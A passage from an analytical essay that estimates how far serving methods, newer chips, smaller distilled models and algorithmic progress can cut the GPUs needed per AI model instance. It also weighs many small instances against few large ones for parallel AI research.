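R1 uses a variant called multi-token prediction, in which extra parts of the model itself do the drafting. In one test by Patel and colleagues, it lowered the cost per million tokens from $0.251 to $0.057, a factor of 4.4. In another, at 150 tokens a second for each user, it lowered the cost from about $2.35 to $0.11, a factor of 21. The second reduction is so large because the hardware can reach that speed without drafting only by using very small batches, while drafting allows larger ones.

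Accuracy did not drop significantly, as expected when the large model checks every token. The gain shrinks in large batches, where the GPUs have less spare computing capacity for checking. It also shrinks in mixture-of-experts models, because checking several proposed tokens uses more experts than processing one. The drafting parts make the replica slightly larger. On Hopper chips, NVIDIA could fit them alongside Nemotron only by storing the weights in 4 bits.

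### Bigger chips and larger linked groups

GPUs in the same server or rack exchange data over fast links. A B200 server links eight GPUs, and a GB200 rack links 72. On these current Nvidia systems, each GPU can send 900 GB a second to others in its linked group, but only 50 to 100 GB a second to GPUs outside it.

A larger group of GPUs makes it practical to spread one copy of the model more widely, a technique called wide expert parallelism. Each GPU holds 32 of R1's 256 experts per layer when the model is spread over eight GPUs, but only four when it is spread over 64. The freed memory can hold caches, and each expert that a GPU reads from memory serves tokens from eight times as many GPUs. Eight separate servers would each have to store and read their own copy of the model. The replica is eight times larger, but each stream takes up less GPU capacity, so a low count of GPUs per replica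 can be a sign of inefficient serving.

Patel and colleagues found that a GB200 rack produced just under three times as much output per GPU as B200 servers at 60 tokens a second per user. At 130 tokens a second, the advantage almost disappeared because the batches were small enough for eight GPUs to handle.

Gains are larger between generations of chips. At 116 tokens a second per stream, a GPU in a GB300 rack running R1 with 4-bit weights had up to 100 times the output of an H100 with 8-bit weights, so R1 needed as little as a hundredth as many GPUs per stream. Both setups used wide expert parallelism, split stages and multi-token prediction. But 116 tokens a second is close to the limit for H100s, where they handle very few streams. Allowing for the newer chips' higher price, output per dollar rose 65-fold at that speed and 9.7-fold at 40 tokens a second.

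Vendors' figures for whole services combine even more factors. NVIDIA's *Leading Inference Providers Achieve Lowest Token Cost With Open Source Models* reports that companies cut their cost per token by up to ten times by moving from Hopper to Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200. According to VentureBeat, the savings of four to ten times also required better software and a switch from proprietary to open models. Switching models doesn't change how efficiently a given model runs.

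Rated speed can also mislead. Blackwell Ultra, the chip in the GB300 rack, is rated at 1.5 times the 4-bit arithmetic speed of ordinary Blackwell, but it was only 1.1 times as fast in the benchmark's 4-bit tests. Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, is rated at five times Blackwell's 4-bit speed for inference, according to NVIDIA's *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference*. Memory grows much less. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware and model size, puts a 72-GPU Rubin rack at about 20 terabytes, compared with about 14 for a GB200 rack.

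### What the factors multiply to

The reported factors for each method can't all be multiplied together. With 3.2 for 4-bit weights, 1.9 for pruning, 2 for an 8-bit cache, 4.4 for multi-token prediction, 3 for the rack with split stages and 5 for Rubin, the product is about 800. Large 4 would then need 0.00016 GPU for a stream of 128,000 tokens, or one GPU for every 6,400 agents. The agents' caches alone would take up almost 29 terabytes at 35 KB per token, or 14 after halving them, which is far more memory than any GPU has.

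Some of the factors don't apply to Large 4 because the count already includes them. The count started from 8 bits, not 16, and assumed three tokens per pass. The cache of 35 KB per token is probably 8-bit too, since R1's 8-bit cache takes about 61 KB per token. Pruning is left out because nobody has shown that it works at this size without retraining.

Other factors overlap. The table shows the GPUs per stream for Large 4 at 40 tokens a second, calculated as before. The calculation excludes the extra traffic between GPUs in the rack and the non-expert weights that each GPU may have to store separately.

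| Setup | 8,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Eight B200s, 8-bit weights | 0.011 | 0.125 |
| Four B200s, 4-bit weights | 0.018 | 0.29 |
| Eight B200s, 4-bit weights | 0.006 | 0.05 |
| Rack of 72, 8-bit weights | 0.011 | 0.029 |
| Rack of 72, 4-bit weights | 0.006 | 0.028 |

For long texts, 4-bit weights alone improve the count 2.5 times, and the rack alone improves it 4.3 times. Together they improve it only 4.5 times, rather than the almost 11 times you would get by multiplying the two gains, because both reduce the time and memory each GPU uses for weights. In the rack, the 8-bit weights already take up less than a tenth of the memory, so halving them hardly helps. A 1-bit version would add only about 3% more streams.

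For short texts, the limit is how fast each GPU can do arithmetic. Blackwell GPUs do 4-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 8-bit, and linking more GPUs doesn't make any of them calculate faster.

Rubin has the same two limits. Short streams could gain the full factor of five if the chip reaches its rated speed. Long streams would fill the rack's 20 terabytes of memory first, at about 0.017 GPU per stream, a gain of 1.7 times.

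| Method | Reported factor | Left for Large 4, 8,000 tokens | Left for Large 4, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 3.2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Pruning | 1.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 8-bit cache | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Several tokens per pass | 4.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Linked rack, split stages | 3 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Rubin | 5 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Product | about 800 | 10 | about 7.5 |

The figure for short texts may be too low, because the calculation leaves out the gain from splitting the stages. If the near-tripling that Patel and colleagues measured on racks applied in full, the figure would be about 30.

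Most of the remaining methods are also already in use. By their account, the top labs all combine 4-bit weights, split stages and wide expert parallelism. The labs don't publish their setups, but they have good reason to use methods that open software offers for free. For a lab that already uses all of these, only the new chip would cut the number of GPUs further, by a factor of 1.7 for long texts and 5 for short ones. The naive product of 800 is 160 to 470 times larger.

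Better software might reduce the number of GPUs somewhat further. Nvidia claims that the performance of DeepSeek V4 on Blackwell rose up to fivefold within about a month across two open software packages. Such jumps are common just after a model's release, when software doesn't yet support it well, and they probably come largely from switching on the methods above. Mature setups improve much less. For example, the output of a single H200 server running R1 on Nvidia's own software didn't change in four months.

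These methods seem unable to cut the GPUs a finished model needs at a fixed speed by another factor of 100 from today's best practice. That would require a much smaller cache for long streams and much less arithmetic per token for short ones, which generally means training a different model.

### Whether a bigger GPU counts as a cut

Nesov argues that the memory of a linked group determines how large a flagship model can be. If a model doesn't fit in one group, the operator can spread its layers over several, but the model then runs more slowly because every token has to pass through the groups one after another.

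He assumes that customers want up to 80 tokens a second and that speculative decoding gives three tokens per pass, so a pass may take 37.5 milliseconds. Half of each group's memory holds weights and the other half caches. A token that passes through *N* groups waits for all the weights to be read, which takes *N*/2 times as long as reading one GPU's full memory. Reading the caches takes another half of that time in total, because only one *N*th of the streams is active in each group at a given moment. The condition is therefore

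(*N* + 1) × *T* ÷ 2 ≤ 37.5 milliseconds

where *T* is the time a GPU takes to read its whole memory. With 4-bit weights, each byte holds two parameters, so the largest model in trillions of parameters is simply *N* times the group's memory in terabytes.

| Linked group | Memory | *T* | Groups in a row | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server of eight H100s | 0.64 TB | 20 ms | 2 | 1.3 trillion |
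| GB200 rack | 14 TB | 24 ms | 2 | 27 trillion |
| Rubin rack | 20 TB | 13 ms | 4 | 83 trillion |
| Rubin Ultra rack | 110 TB | 13 ms | 4 | 442 trillion |

Training compute also limits model size. Nesov estimates that in 2024 labs had enough computing power to train a model of 4.2 trillion parameters, but their servers could run a model only about a quarter that size at a useful speed. Once the GB200 racks arrived, training became the tighter limit, and he expects flagship models of about 10 trillion parameters in 2026 and 240 trillion in 2028. He estimates that new hardware takes six to nine months to go from first deliveries to first cloud offers, and that it takes another 12 to 18 months for a lab to get enough racks to serve all its users.

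The size limit is less strict than the table suggests. Nesov assumes that all the experts in one layer must sit within a linked group, but DeepSeek has run V3 without doing this, and Patel and colleagues describe spreading R1's experts across eight servers over the slower network. A lab can also sell a slow flagship if customers will pay for it. Still, the direction seems right, since a model that needs ten servers in sequence would be too slow for most uses.

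If he is right, labs use much of each hardware gain to run larger models. One copy of his 10-trillion-parameter model of 2026 takes up a rack of 72 GPUs, whereas a model at the size limit of the H100 era took up two servers, or 16 GPUs. The number of GPUs has grown even though each one now has more than twice the memory.

A model that stays the same needs fewer GPUs as the memory of each GPU grows. The 4-bit version of Large 4 needs eight H100s or four B200s just for its weights. A single Rubin Ultra GPU, with 768 GB on Nesov's assumptions, could hold them. That would be one-eighth as many GPUs as with H100s, but no less total memory, because a Rubin Ultra has nearly ten times the memory of an H100. Similarly, vLLM lists eight H200s for Large 3 at 8 bits and four B200s at 4 bits, which halves the number of GPUs but reduces total memory by only a third.

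Cost and power are better measures, and estimates for Rubin differ widely on both. According to CFOtech Asia, Nvidia projects up to ten times Blackwell's output per megawatt for mixtures of experts, at a tenth of the cost per token. Nesov uses a lower rating, 3.5 times the arithmetic per chip, and estimates that the chip costs 90% more to run, which makes arithmetic only 1.8 times cheaper. Nvidia's figure is a best case that probably depends on a favourable speed, as the hundredfold gain over the H100 did. Nesov's estimate covers only arithmetic and is the safer guide for short streams at ordinary speeds.

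A bigger GPU therefore counts as a real cut only to the extent that it does the same work for less money or power. This matters most when dividing a lab's chips by the chips per stream. Suppose a lab has a million H100-equivalents, all of them B200s. At 8 bits, a B200 does about 2.5 times the arithmetic of an H100, so the lab has 400,000 B200s. At 0.125 B200 per stream, they can run 3.2 million copies of Large 4 with 128,000 tokens each. Dividing the million by 0.125 gives 8 million, which is too high because it counts the B200's advantage over the H100 twice.

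## Reaching the same ability with a smaller model

Serving a finished model more efficiently reduces the GPUs it needs by well under a hundredfold, so the rest of a hundredfold cut would have to come from a different model that does the same work with fewer weights. There is strong evidence that a model using far fewer GPUs can match what the best model could do a year ago, but weak evidence that it can match what the best model can do now. People who expect a hundredfold cut often confuse these two claims.

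### Last year's ability on one GPU

Epoch AI compared models that fit on a single gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, with the best models of any size. In data up to August 2025, the small models matched the best models' scores 6 to 12 months later. OpenAI's o1 scored 75% in December 2024 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Seven months later, LG's EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% with 32 billion parameters.

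GPT-4 scored 31% on the same test in June 2023. A year later, Google's Gemma 2 scored 36% with 27 billion parameters, 67 times fewer than GPT-4's estimated 1.8 trillion. The arithmetic per token fell by a smaller factor, because GPT-4 reportedly used only some of its weights for each token.

*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measures the trend across many open models. For each model, it divides the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score by the number the model has. The best value of this ratio doubled about every 3.3 months, so the parameters needed for a fixed score fell about twelvefold a year.

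Benchmarks probably overstate the ability of small models, because developers are more likely to tune these models for specific tests. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If the same correction applies to small models, the lag is one to two years. Anyone willing to wait that long would still need far less hardware.

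### Learning from a larger model

Small models catch up partly through distillation, in which a large "teacher" model helps to train a small "student". The developer runs text through the teacher and records the probability it gives to every possible next token, and the student trains to reproduce those probabilities. They give the student more to learn from than ordinary text, which supplies only one correct next word. After "The capital of Australia is", for example, the teacher might give 90% to Canberra and 6% to Sydney.

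In another version, the teacher writes out solutions and the student trains on them as ordinary text. DeepSeek used this method in January 2025 to train the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on text from R1, a model 20 times as large. In Epoch AI's data, the standard Qwen2.5 32B scores 47% on GPQA Diamond and the distilled version scores 62%. Both take up the same memory, but the distilled version learned to reason at length, so it writes many more tokens per answer.

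Claims about how much distillation saves often refer to training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. But it had only 40% fewer parameters, so its weights took up about 40% less memory.

Distillation also doesn't make a student model more capable than its teacher, so somebody has to train and run the large model before distilling it into a smaller one.

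### Training a small model for longer

A developer can also make up for a smaller model by training it on more data. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimate how far this can go. They start from a formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

loss = E + A ÷ Nᵃ + B ÷ Dᵇ

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains however large the model and dataset are, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, and generating one token takes about 2 × N. A developer who reduces N can keep the loss the same by increasing D, which increases the computation needed for training and reduces it for inference. But A ÷ Nᵃ grows as the model shrinks, and below some size no amount of data can make up for it.

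Under this formula, a developer can cut inference compute about fivefold by using about 16 times more training compute, but further cuts take disproportionately more training. Pruning can cut inference compute about tenfold with roughly five times more training compute, although that result comes from image models. Villalobos and Atkinson expect that most tasks allow about a tenfold cut in inference compute with 10 to 100 times more training compute.

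Multiplying the cuts from the two methods to get a fiftyfold cut would be a mistake, because both reduce the number of parameters, and methods that work the same way tend to interfere with each other.

Developers have also already used part of this saving. Chinchilla, the 2022 model that researchers treat as the reference for efficient training, was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Qwen2.5-72B was trained on 18 trillion tokens, or 250 per parameter. According to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, Qwen2.5-72B came close to GPT-4o with about a sixth of the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B.

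Training a smaller model to the same ability is hardest at the frontier, because a lab that has just put most of its training compute into its best model doesn't have the 10 to 100 times more that this would take. If its compute kept growing fourfold a year, as forecasts imply for 2026, the lab would have ten times as much after 1.7 years and a hundred times as much after 3.3 years, and by then the original model would no longer be the best.

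### How fast the requirement falls

Better methods shorten that wait because they reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability. Estimates of the yearly reduction vary from about 3 to 60 times, mainly because they measure different things.

The often-quoted factor of 3 per year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers only the pretraining of models from 2012 to 2023. Over that period, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 7.8 months, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

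*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one capability score and arrives at about 6. It assumes that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the gain from more compute and b reflects the quality of the methods and data. Llama models that share a training recipe give an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. The result is very sensitive to k. The Llama 2 models alone give a factor of 4 and the Llama 3.1 models give 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. The calculation also leaves out distilled models.

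The highest estimates include distilled models and measure catch-up, meaning how quickly later models reach an existing score with less compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) tracks the smallest training run that has reached each of a series of score levels. The compute needed falls by a factor of 16 a year at the median level, and by a factor of about 60 in a weighted average.

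Estimates for single levels range from 2 to 30,000, so the average is not very reliable. A level's trend looks steep if the first model to reach it was trained inefficiently, as critics say xAI's Grok 3 was. Removing Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B lowers the average to 44 but leaves the median at 16. Critics also point out that newer models are better tuned to benchmarks, and that reasoning models need less training partly because they use more compute at inference. MIRI's overall estimate is 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

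Epoch AI estimates about 10 from its review of the literature, with an interval from 2 to 50. It attributes much of the progress to better data, and some to methods that help more at larger scale. In one experiment, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. Gains like these help a lab build large models more than small ones.

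The time to a hundredfold cut follows from the yearly factor:

years = log 100 ÷ log(yearly factor)

| Yearly factor | Years to a hundredfold cut | Estimates near this factor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | Pretraining compute, 2012–2023 |
| 6 | 2.6 | Training compute without distilled models |
| 10 | 2.0 | Best guess for all training compute |
| 50 | 1.2 | High estimates of catch-up |

These are all estimates of training compute, which doesn't translate directly into GPUs per instance. Training compute depends on parameters times data. If better methods cut it a hundredfold and the developer reduces parameters and data equally, the model becomes only ten times smaller. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, a model a hundred times smaller would then take 8.4 years.

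### What the price of a fixed score shows

Prices are a more direct measure of inference. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, 2025) calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025, counting every token the models wrote, and compared models with equal scores. Among the models that offered the best value at the time, the price of a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

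Only part of that fall reflects less computation. To separate out profit margins, the researchers used open models, whose prices stay closer to cost because they face more competition. They then divided the fall in those prices by the yearly improvement in hardware prices to remove the effect of cheaper hardware.

| Test | Fall in price per year | Shrinking margins | Cheaper hardware | Less computation |
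|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 | 1.15 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 3.3 |

The last column is the most useful for counting GPUs. It includes gains from better serving software as well as better models, so it overlaps with the savings from lower precision and similar methods.

A hundredfold cut takes about four years at a factor of 3.2 a year. The 90% interval for GPQA Diamond is a factor of 1.5 to 6.8 a year, which gives a range of 2.4 to 10.7 years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* still used the estimate of 3.2 in October 2026 and described it as close to the rate for pretraining.

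The price fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Across all open models, including poor-value ones, the price on GPQA didn't measurably fall.

There is much less evidence for agents. On SWE-bench Verified, where models repair real software, Gundlach and colleagues had only 13 data points in their main sample. The yearly change in price could be anything from a rise of almost half to a 32-fold fall. GPQA and AIME questions are also short, and a long-running agent's KV cache doesn't necessarily shrink in proportion to the model.

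### What a single-GPU model can do now

Testing whether fewer GPUs can deliver today's best ability requires comparing models from the same period. *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?*, from the Belgian research institute imec, does this with models available in mid-2026. imec gave the same 64 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, to three open models on its own or rented hardware and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The table also shows roughly how many coding sessions each machine could run at once before developers would find it too slow.

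| Model | Hardware | Tasks solved | Sessions | GPUs per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | One H200 | 37.1% | 32 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Four H200s | 41.9% | 32 | 0.125 |
| GLM-5.2 | Eight B200s | 63.3% | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's service | 62.5% | Unknown | Unknown |

The single-GPU model solved about 24 of the 64 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 each solved about 40. With so few tasks, the difference between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 is not meaningful, but the single-GPU model's gap of about 16 tasks is too large to be luck.

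GLM-5.2 used about 32 times as many GPUs per session, and newer ones. Better settings would remove some of that difference, because imec ran the software largely untuned and suspects that speculative decoding slowed GLM-5.2 when many sessions ran at once. Even at eight sessions, GLM-5.2 took about three times as long per task as Opus. The test therefore shows that developers who can accept fewer solved tasks can use far fewer GPUs, but no small model in it matched the best.

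In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicts that a future model as capable as GLM-5.2 will run on one RTX 5090 by late 2027, about 18 months after the talk. That card has 32 GB of memory, and the eight B200s have 48 times as much, so memory would have to fall by a factor of 13 a year. This is close to the rate in *Densing Law of LLMs* but about four times the factor for computation inferred from prices. Osman's forecast also concerns a replica that might serve only one person, so it is weak evidence about GPUs per stream on a busy server.

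### The argument for a millionfold cut

Some researchers expect far larger savings. Andrew Trask argues in *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved* that current methods waste almost all the computing power they use. Racing labs had good reason to tolerate this waste, because reaching a capability a few months earlier was worth more to them than the money. Costs have since fallen about tenfold a year, mostly through software, and he sees no sign that the decline is nearly over.

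His estimate has three factors. Better sparsity, meaning that a model uses only the weights relevant to each token, would save a factor of 4,000 to 39 million beyond what DeepSeek's models achieved. Removing surplus parameters would save another 10 to 40. Ending repeated training from scratch would eliminate five-sevenths of a lab's computing. The low end is

1 ÷ (2/7 × 1/4,000 × 1/10) = 140,000

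and the high end is 5.5 billion.

Nearly all of this comes from sparsity. Trask compares GPT-3 to a librarian who reads every book in the library before saying each word of an answer about chess. A mixture of experts is like a librarian who reads only one section, and a better design would be like one who reads only the right book, or the right page. He bases the numbers on how many books libraries hold, and admits that they are crude and rest on intuition.

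Kimi K3 uses about 50 billion parameters per token. Trask's lowest sparsity factor, 4,000, would cut that to 12.5 million, and a factor of 39 million would cut it to about 1,300. By comparison, DistilBERT has about 66 million parameters and can't hold a conversation. Trask also proposes a "cognitive core" of grammar and reasoning that a model would use for every token. Unless that core fits into 12.5 million parameters, a model like K3 couldn't reach even his lowest factor.

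Sparsity has increased quickly, but it hasn't reduced the work per token. The software company Druva compares K3 with Mixtral 8x7B, a model from December 2023. Mixtral uses 27.6% of its weights for each token, while K3 uses 1.8%. But K3 is sixty times as large, so the number of weights in use rose from 12.9 billion to about 50 billion. All the weights still have to stay in memory.

The factor of 10 to 40 for surplus parameters is much more plausible, since distillation, pruning and longer training have all produced savings of this kind. But the factor is measured from GPT-3, and today's models already include much of the gain. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has about an eighth of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, and Epoch AI notes that it does substantially better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad exam.

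Ending retraining would reduce a lab's total demand by at most a factor of 3.5 and wouldn't change the number of GPUs per instance. The argument also depends on labs retraining mainly to update their models' knowledge, but they retrain largely to make the models more capable.

Without the sparsity and retraining factors, Trask's low estimate falls from 140,000 to 10, relative to GPT-3. Breakthroughs could still change this, and he is right that new software can spread much faster than new chips. But the millionfold figure doesn't support a forecast of a hundredfold cut, because almost all of that figure depends on a design that nobody has shown to work.

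### Knowledge needs memory

The facts a model needs to know also limit how small it can be. Li (2026) argues in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that better training can teach the same reasoning skill to fewer parameters, but that a model has to store facts it can't deduce, such as the year an obscure journal was founded. Even if the model can narrow the date to a 500-year period, storing the exact year takes about 9 bits. Experiments suggest that a model can store about 2 to 4 bits of knowledge per parameter.

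Li tested this with 1,400 questions at seven levels of difficulty, from well-known facts to the research fields of scientists with 10 to 50 citations. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, size explained 91% of the variation in scores. Newer models didn't score measurably higher than older ones of the same size. If knowledge had become as compressible as the Densing Law implies, scores at a fixed size would have risen about ten times as fast as they did.

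In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted knowledge better than the number used per token. Sparsity therefore doesn't reduce the memory needed to store knowledge.

At 2 to 4 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters can hold 250 to 500 GB of knowledge, and one with 10 billion can hold 2.5 to 5 GB. The smaller model therefore has to leave out most of what the larger one could store. It tends to keep common facts, because they appear often in the training data, and to lose rare ones first. A benchmark of well-known material can fail to show the loss at all.

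Trask reasonably suggests getting around this by keeping facts outside the model and letting it look them up. That would work well for a question about a journal's founding date, but less well when the model has to recognise that an obscure fact matters before it can search for it. Each search also adds text that the model has to read and keep in its cache, which uses up part of the saving. The knowledge limit is therefore a serious obstacle to replacing a large model with a small one for every task, but less of an obstacle for a narrow job with good reference material.

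### Where the savings go

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their benchmarks grew by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, even as the price of reaching any given score fell. They attribute the increase to larger models and longer reasoning. Since hardware became cheaper, the GPU time needed for those top scores probably grew even faster than the cost.

Longer reasoning can cancel the benefit of a smaller model. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came out about seven and a half months later. The newer model used about a tenth of the training compute, has fewer than half the parameters and scores higher. It still costs more to use, because it generates many more tokens per answer at a similar price per token. The number of GPUs per stream doesn't reflect this, since each stream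 may use less hardware but take much longer to finish a task.

Customers do set some limit on model size. *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026) describes a very large model, evidently GPT-4.5, that OpenAI released in February 2025 at 15 times GPT-4o's price per token. Assuming that GPT-4o ran on a server of eight H100s and that both models had the same margins, Lockwood estimates that the larger model needed about 120 GPUs. This is a rough guess, like any replica size inferred from prices.

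OpenAI announced after two months that it would withdraw the model, and shut it down three months later. Lockwood, who worked on Microsoft's training clusters and now works for a company that sells data storage, concludes that labs have shifted from making models larger to making smaller models that reason. His account of their motives is partly speculation, and some models are still large, such as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. A lab that chooses a smaller reasoning model can run each replica on fewer GPUs but may need more GPU time for each answer.

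## Choosing between many small instances and few large ones

A lab with a fixed stock of GPUs can use them to run more streams, run a larger model, or let each stream reason for longer. Suppose it has 10,000 GPUs and a small model that needs 0.1 GPU per stream, so it can run 100,000 streams. If it switches to a model that needs ten times as many GPUs per stream, it can run only 10,000 streams. If it keeps the small model and lets it write ten times as many tokens per task, it can still run 100,000 streams, but they finish a tenth as many tasks a day.

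Longer reasoning has much the same effect as running fewer copies of a model. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) compares two equally capable models, one that gets its ability from training and one that gets it from using 100 times as much inference on each task. The same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks with the second model, as if there were 1% as many copies, or the same number working at a hundredth of the speed.

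A lab can vary the amount of reasoning more easily than the size of the model, though. As Ord points out, it can spend 1,000 times as much inference on a hard mathematics problem as on a simple question, whereas a larger model costs more to run on every task. The lab also has to train a larger model before using it, so in the short run it can choose only among the models it already has.

### A rule for output

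Epoch AI derives a simple rule for how much work a lab's models can do. Let *T* be the compute spent on training a model and *I* the compute spent on running it. The rule depends on two assumptions about the output, *f*(*T*, *I*).

The first is that twice as many copies of the same model do twice as much work, so output is proportional to inference compute:

*f*(*T*, *I*) = *g*(*T*) × *I*

The second is that a lab can make up for less training with more inference. If it divides training compute by any number *x*, it gets the same output by multiplying inference compute by *xᶜ*:

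*f*(*T*, *I*) = *f*(*T* ÷ *x*, *I* × *xᶜ*)

If we set *x* equal to *T*, the right-hand side becomes *f*(1, *I* × *Tᶜ*). By the first assumption, this equals *g*(1) × *I* × *Tᶜ*. Since *g*(1) is a constant, output is proportional to *I* × *Tᶜ*.

Epoch AI estimates *c* at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. At that value, a lab that doubles both training and inference compute gets four times the output. If its total compute is fixed, it gets the most output by splitting it equally between the two, because the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal.

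The rule strongly favours large models. A model with ten times the parameters, trained on ten times the data, takes 100 times the training compute. If *c* is 1, the rule implies that this model would produce 100 times the output from the same inference compute. That compute would run only about a tenth as many streams, so each stream would have to be 1,000 times as productive. This is believable for problems the smaller model almost never solves, but not for work the smaller model already does well, such as summarising an email.

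The second assumption fails in such cases. Epoch AI says that the trade-off usually holds over only a few orders of magnitude. For any given task, training beyond some level doesn't help, and no model can do the task with less than some minimum amount of computation. Ord gives similar limits. He says that increasing inference compute tenfold helps about as much as increasing pretraining compute 3 to 10 times, and that the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude. His figures imply a *c* between 1 and 2. They come from Villalobos and Atkinson's work for Epoch AI, so they don't independently confirm Epoch AI's estimate.

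The first assumption is reasonable when the tasks are separate, as when a model answers questions from different customers. Even then, extra output may sell for less, which the rule doesn't account for. The assumption is much weaker when thousands of streams work on one project.

### The penalty for parallel work

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026), an Epoch AI report on the limits of using many virtual researchers at once, starts from a contrast between manufacturing and research. Building a second identical factory can double output, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because making the same discovery twice doesn't make it more useful.

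He identifies two obstacles in AI research. First, some steps have to wait for others, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make any single experiment shorter. Second, workers need to avoid duplicating each other, learn from each other's results and agree on what to try next. Copies of one model may find this easier than people do, because they can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs directly. But they also share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

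A common way to put a number on the penalty is

effort = (number of workers)^λ

where λ is 1 if there is no penalty and smaller if the workers get in each other's way. If λ is 0.5, effort grows with the square root of the number of workers, and ten times as many workers provide 3.2 times the effort.

In the example above, the 100,000 small streams would provide √100,000, or 316, units of effort. The 10,000 streams of the larger model would provide 100 units if each were as productive as a small one. The larger model is therefore the better choice if each of its streams is more than 3.2 times as productive as a small one. Without the penalty, each would have to be more than ten times as productive.

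| Exponent λ | Productivity needed if a stream takes 10 times the GPUs | If it takes 100 times the GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 4 |

Nobody knows the right exponent for AI workers. The square root is only an illustration, and Trammell gives no exponent. The forum post *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* uses 0.7 for a lab that grows from 800 to 4,000 researchers and 0.3 for one that grows from 4,000 to 200,000. In the comments, its author also mentions 0.4, which probably comes from studies of human software engineers.

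The same calculation applies to speed. In the InferenceX benchmark, making streams about ten times faster took roughly 300 times as many GPUs per stream. If λ is 0.5, running a 300th as many streams reduces effort about 17-fold, which outweighs the tenfold gain in speed. If λ is 0.4, the reduction is about tenfold, so the gain and loss roughly cancel.

Trammell thinks that even this formula is too optimistic for very large numbers of researchers, because it implies that enough of them could make progress as fast as anyone liked. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, since they have to find improvements, install them and test them over several rounds. He proposes instead that useful research effort equals either the effort available or the amount that current tools can coordinate, whichever is smaller.

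The ceiling can rise, for instance when a lab builds better software for teams of agents. If it rises at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, it never limits progress. If it rises more slowly, progress may still accelerate, but later. In the worst case, automating research raises the rate of progress once, after which it stays roughly constant.

### Many attempts at one problem

The simplest use of many streams is to give them all the same problem and keep the best answer. Brown (2025), in *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute*, sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt each. With 10,000 attempts each, it produced at least one correct answer for 7.1% of them.

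That is an increase of more than 300 times, but it took 10,000 times as many attempts. If every problem had the same 0.02% chance of success on each attempt, 10,000 attempts would have solved about 86% of them. The actual figure is much lower because most of the problems were nearly or completely beyond the model's ability, so repeated attempts at them helped little or not at all.

Making many attempts also requires a way to pick out the right answer. A program can do this by running tests on code or checking a formal proof. With such checks, Brown got repeated attempts by Llama-8B to beat a single attempt by the much larger GPT-4o on every task he tried. Choosing the most common answer fails when only one attempt in 10,000 is right. For real software repairs, Brown had a model that couldn't see the official tests write its own and choose among ten candidate fixes. This closed about half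 of the gap between making a single attempt and always choosing a correct fix when there was one.

Running many attempts at one problem can take fewer GPUs than running the same number of unrelated streams, because the attempts all start from the same text and the server can read that part of the cache once for the whole group. Brown's software for doing this raised throughput by up to ten times.

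A lab can also spend the same tokens on one long attempt. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches at the UK's AI Security Institute in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks, allowing 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. They then calculated how the models would have scored if ten shorter attempts had shared the same total.

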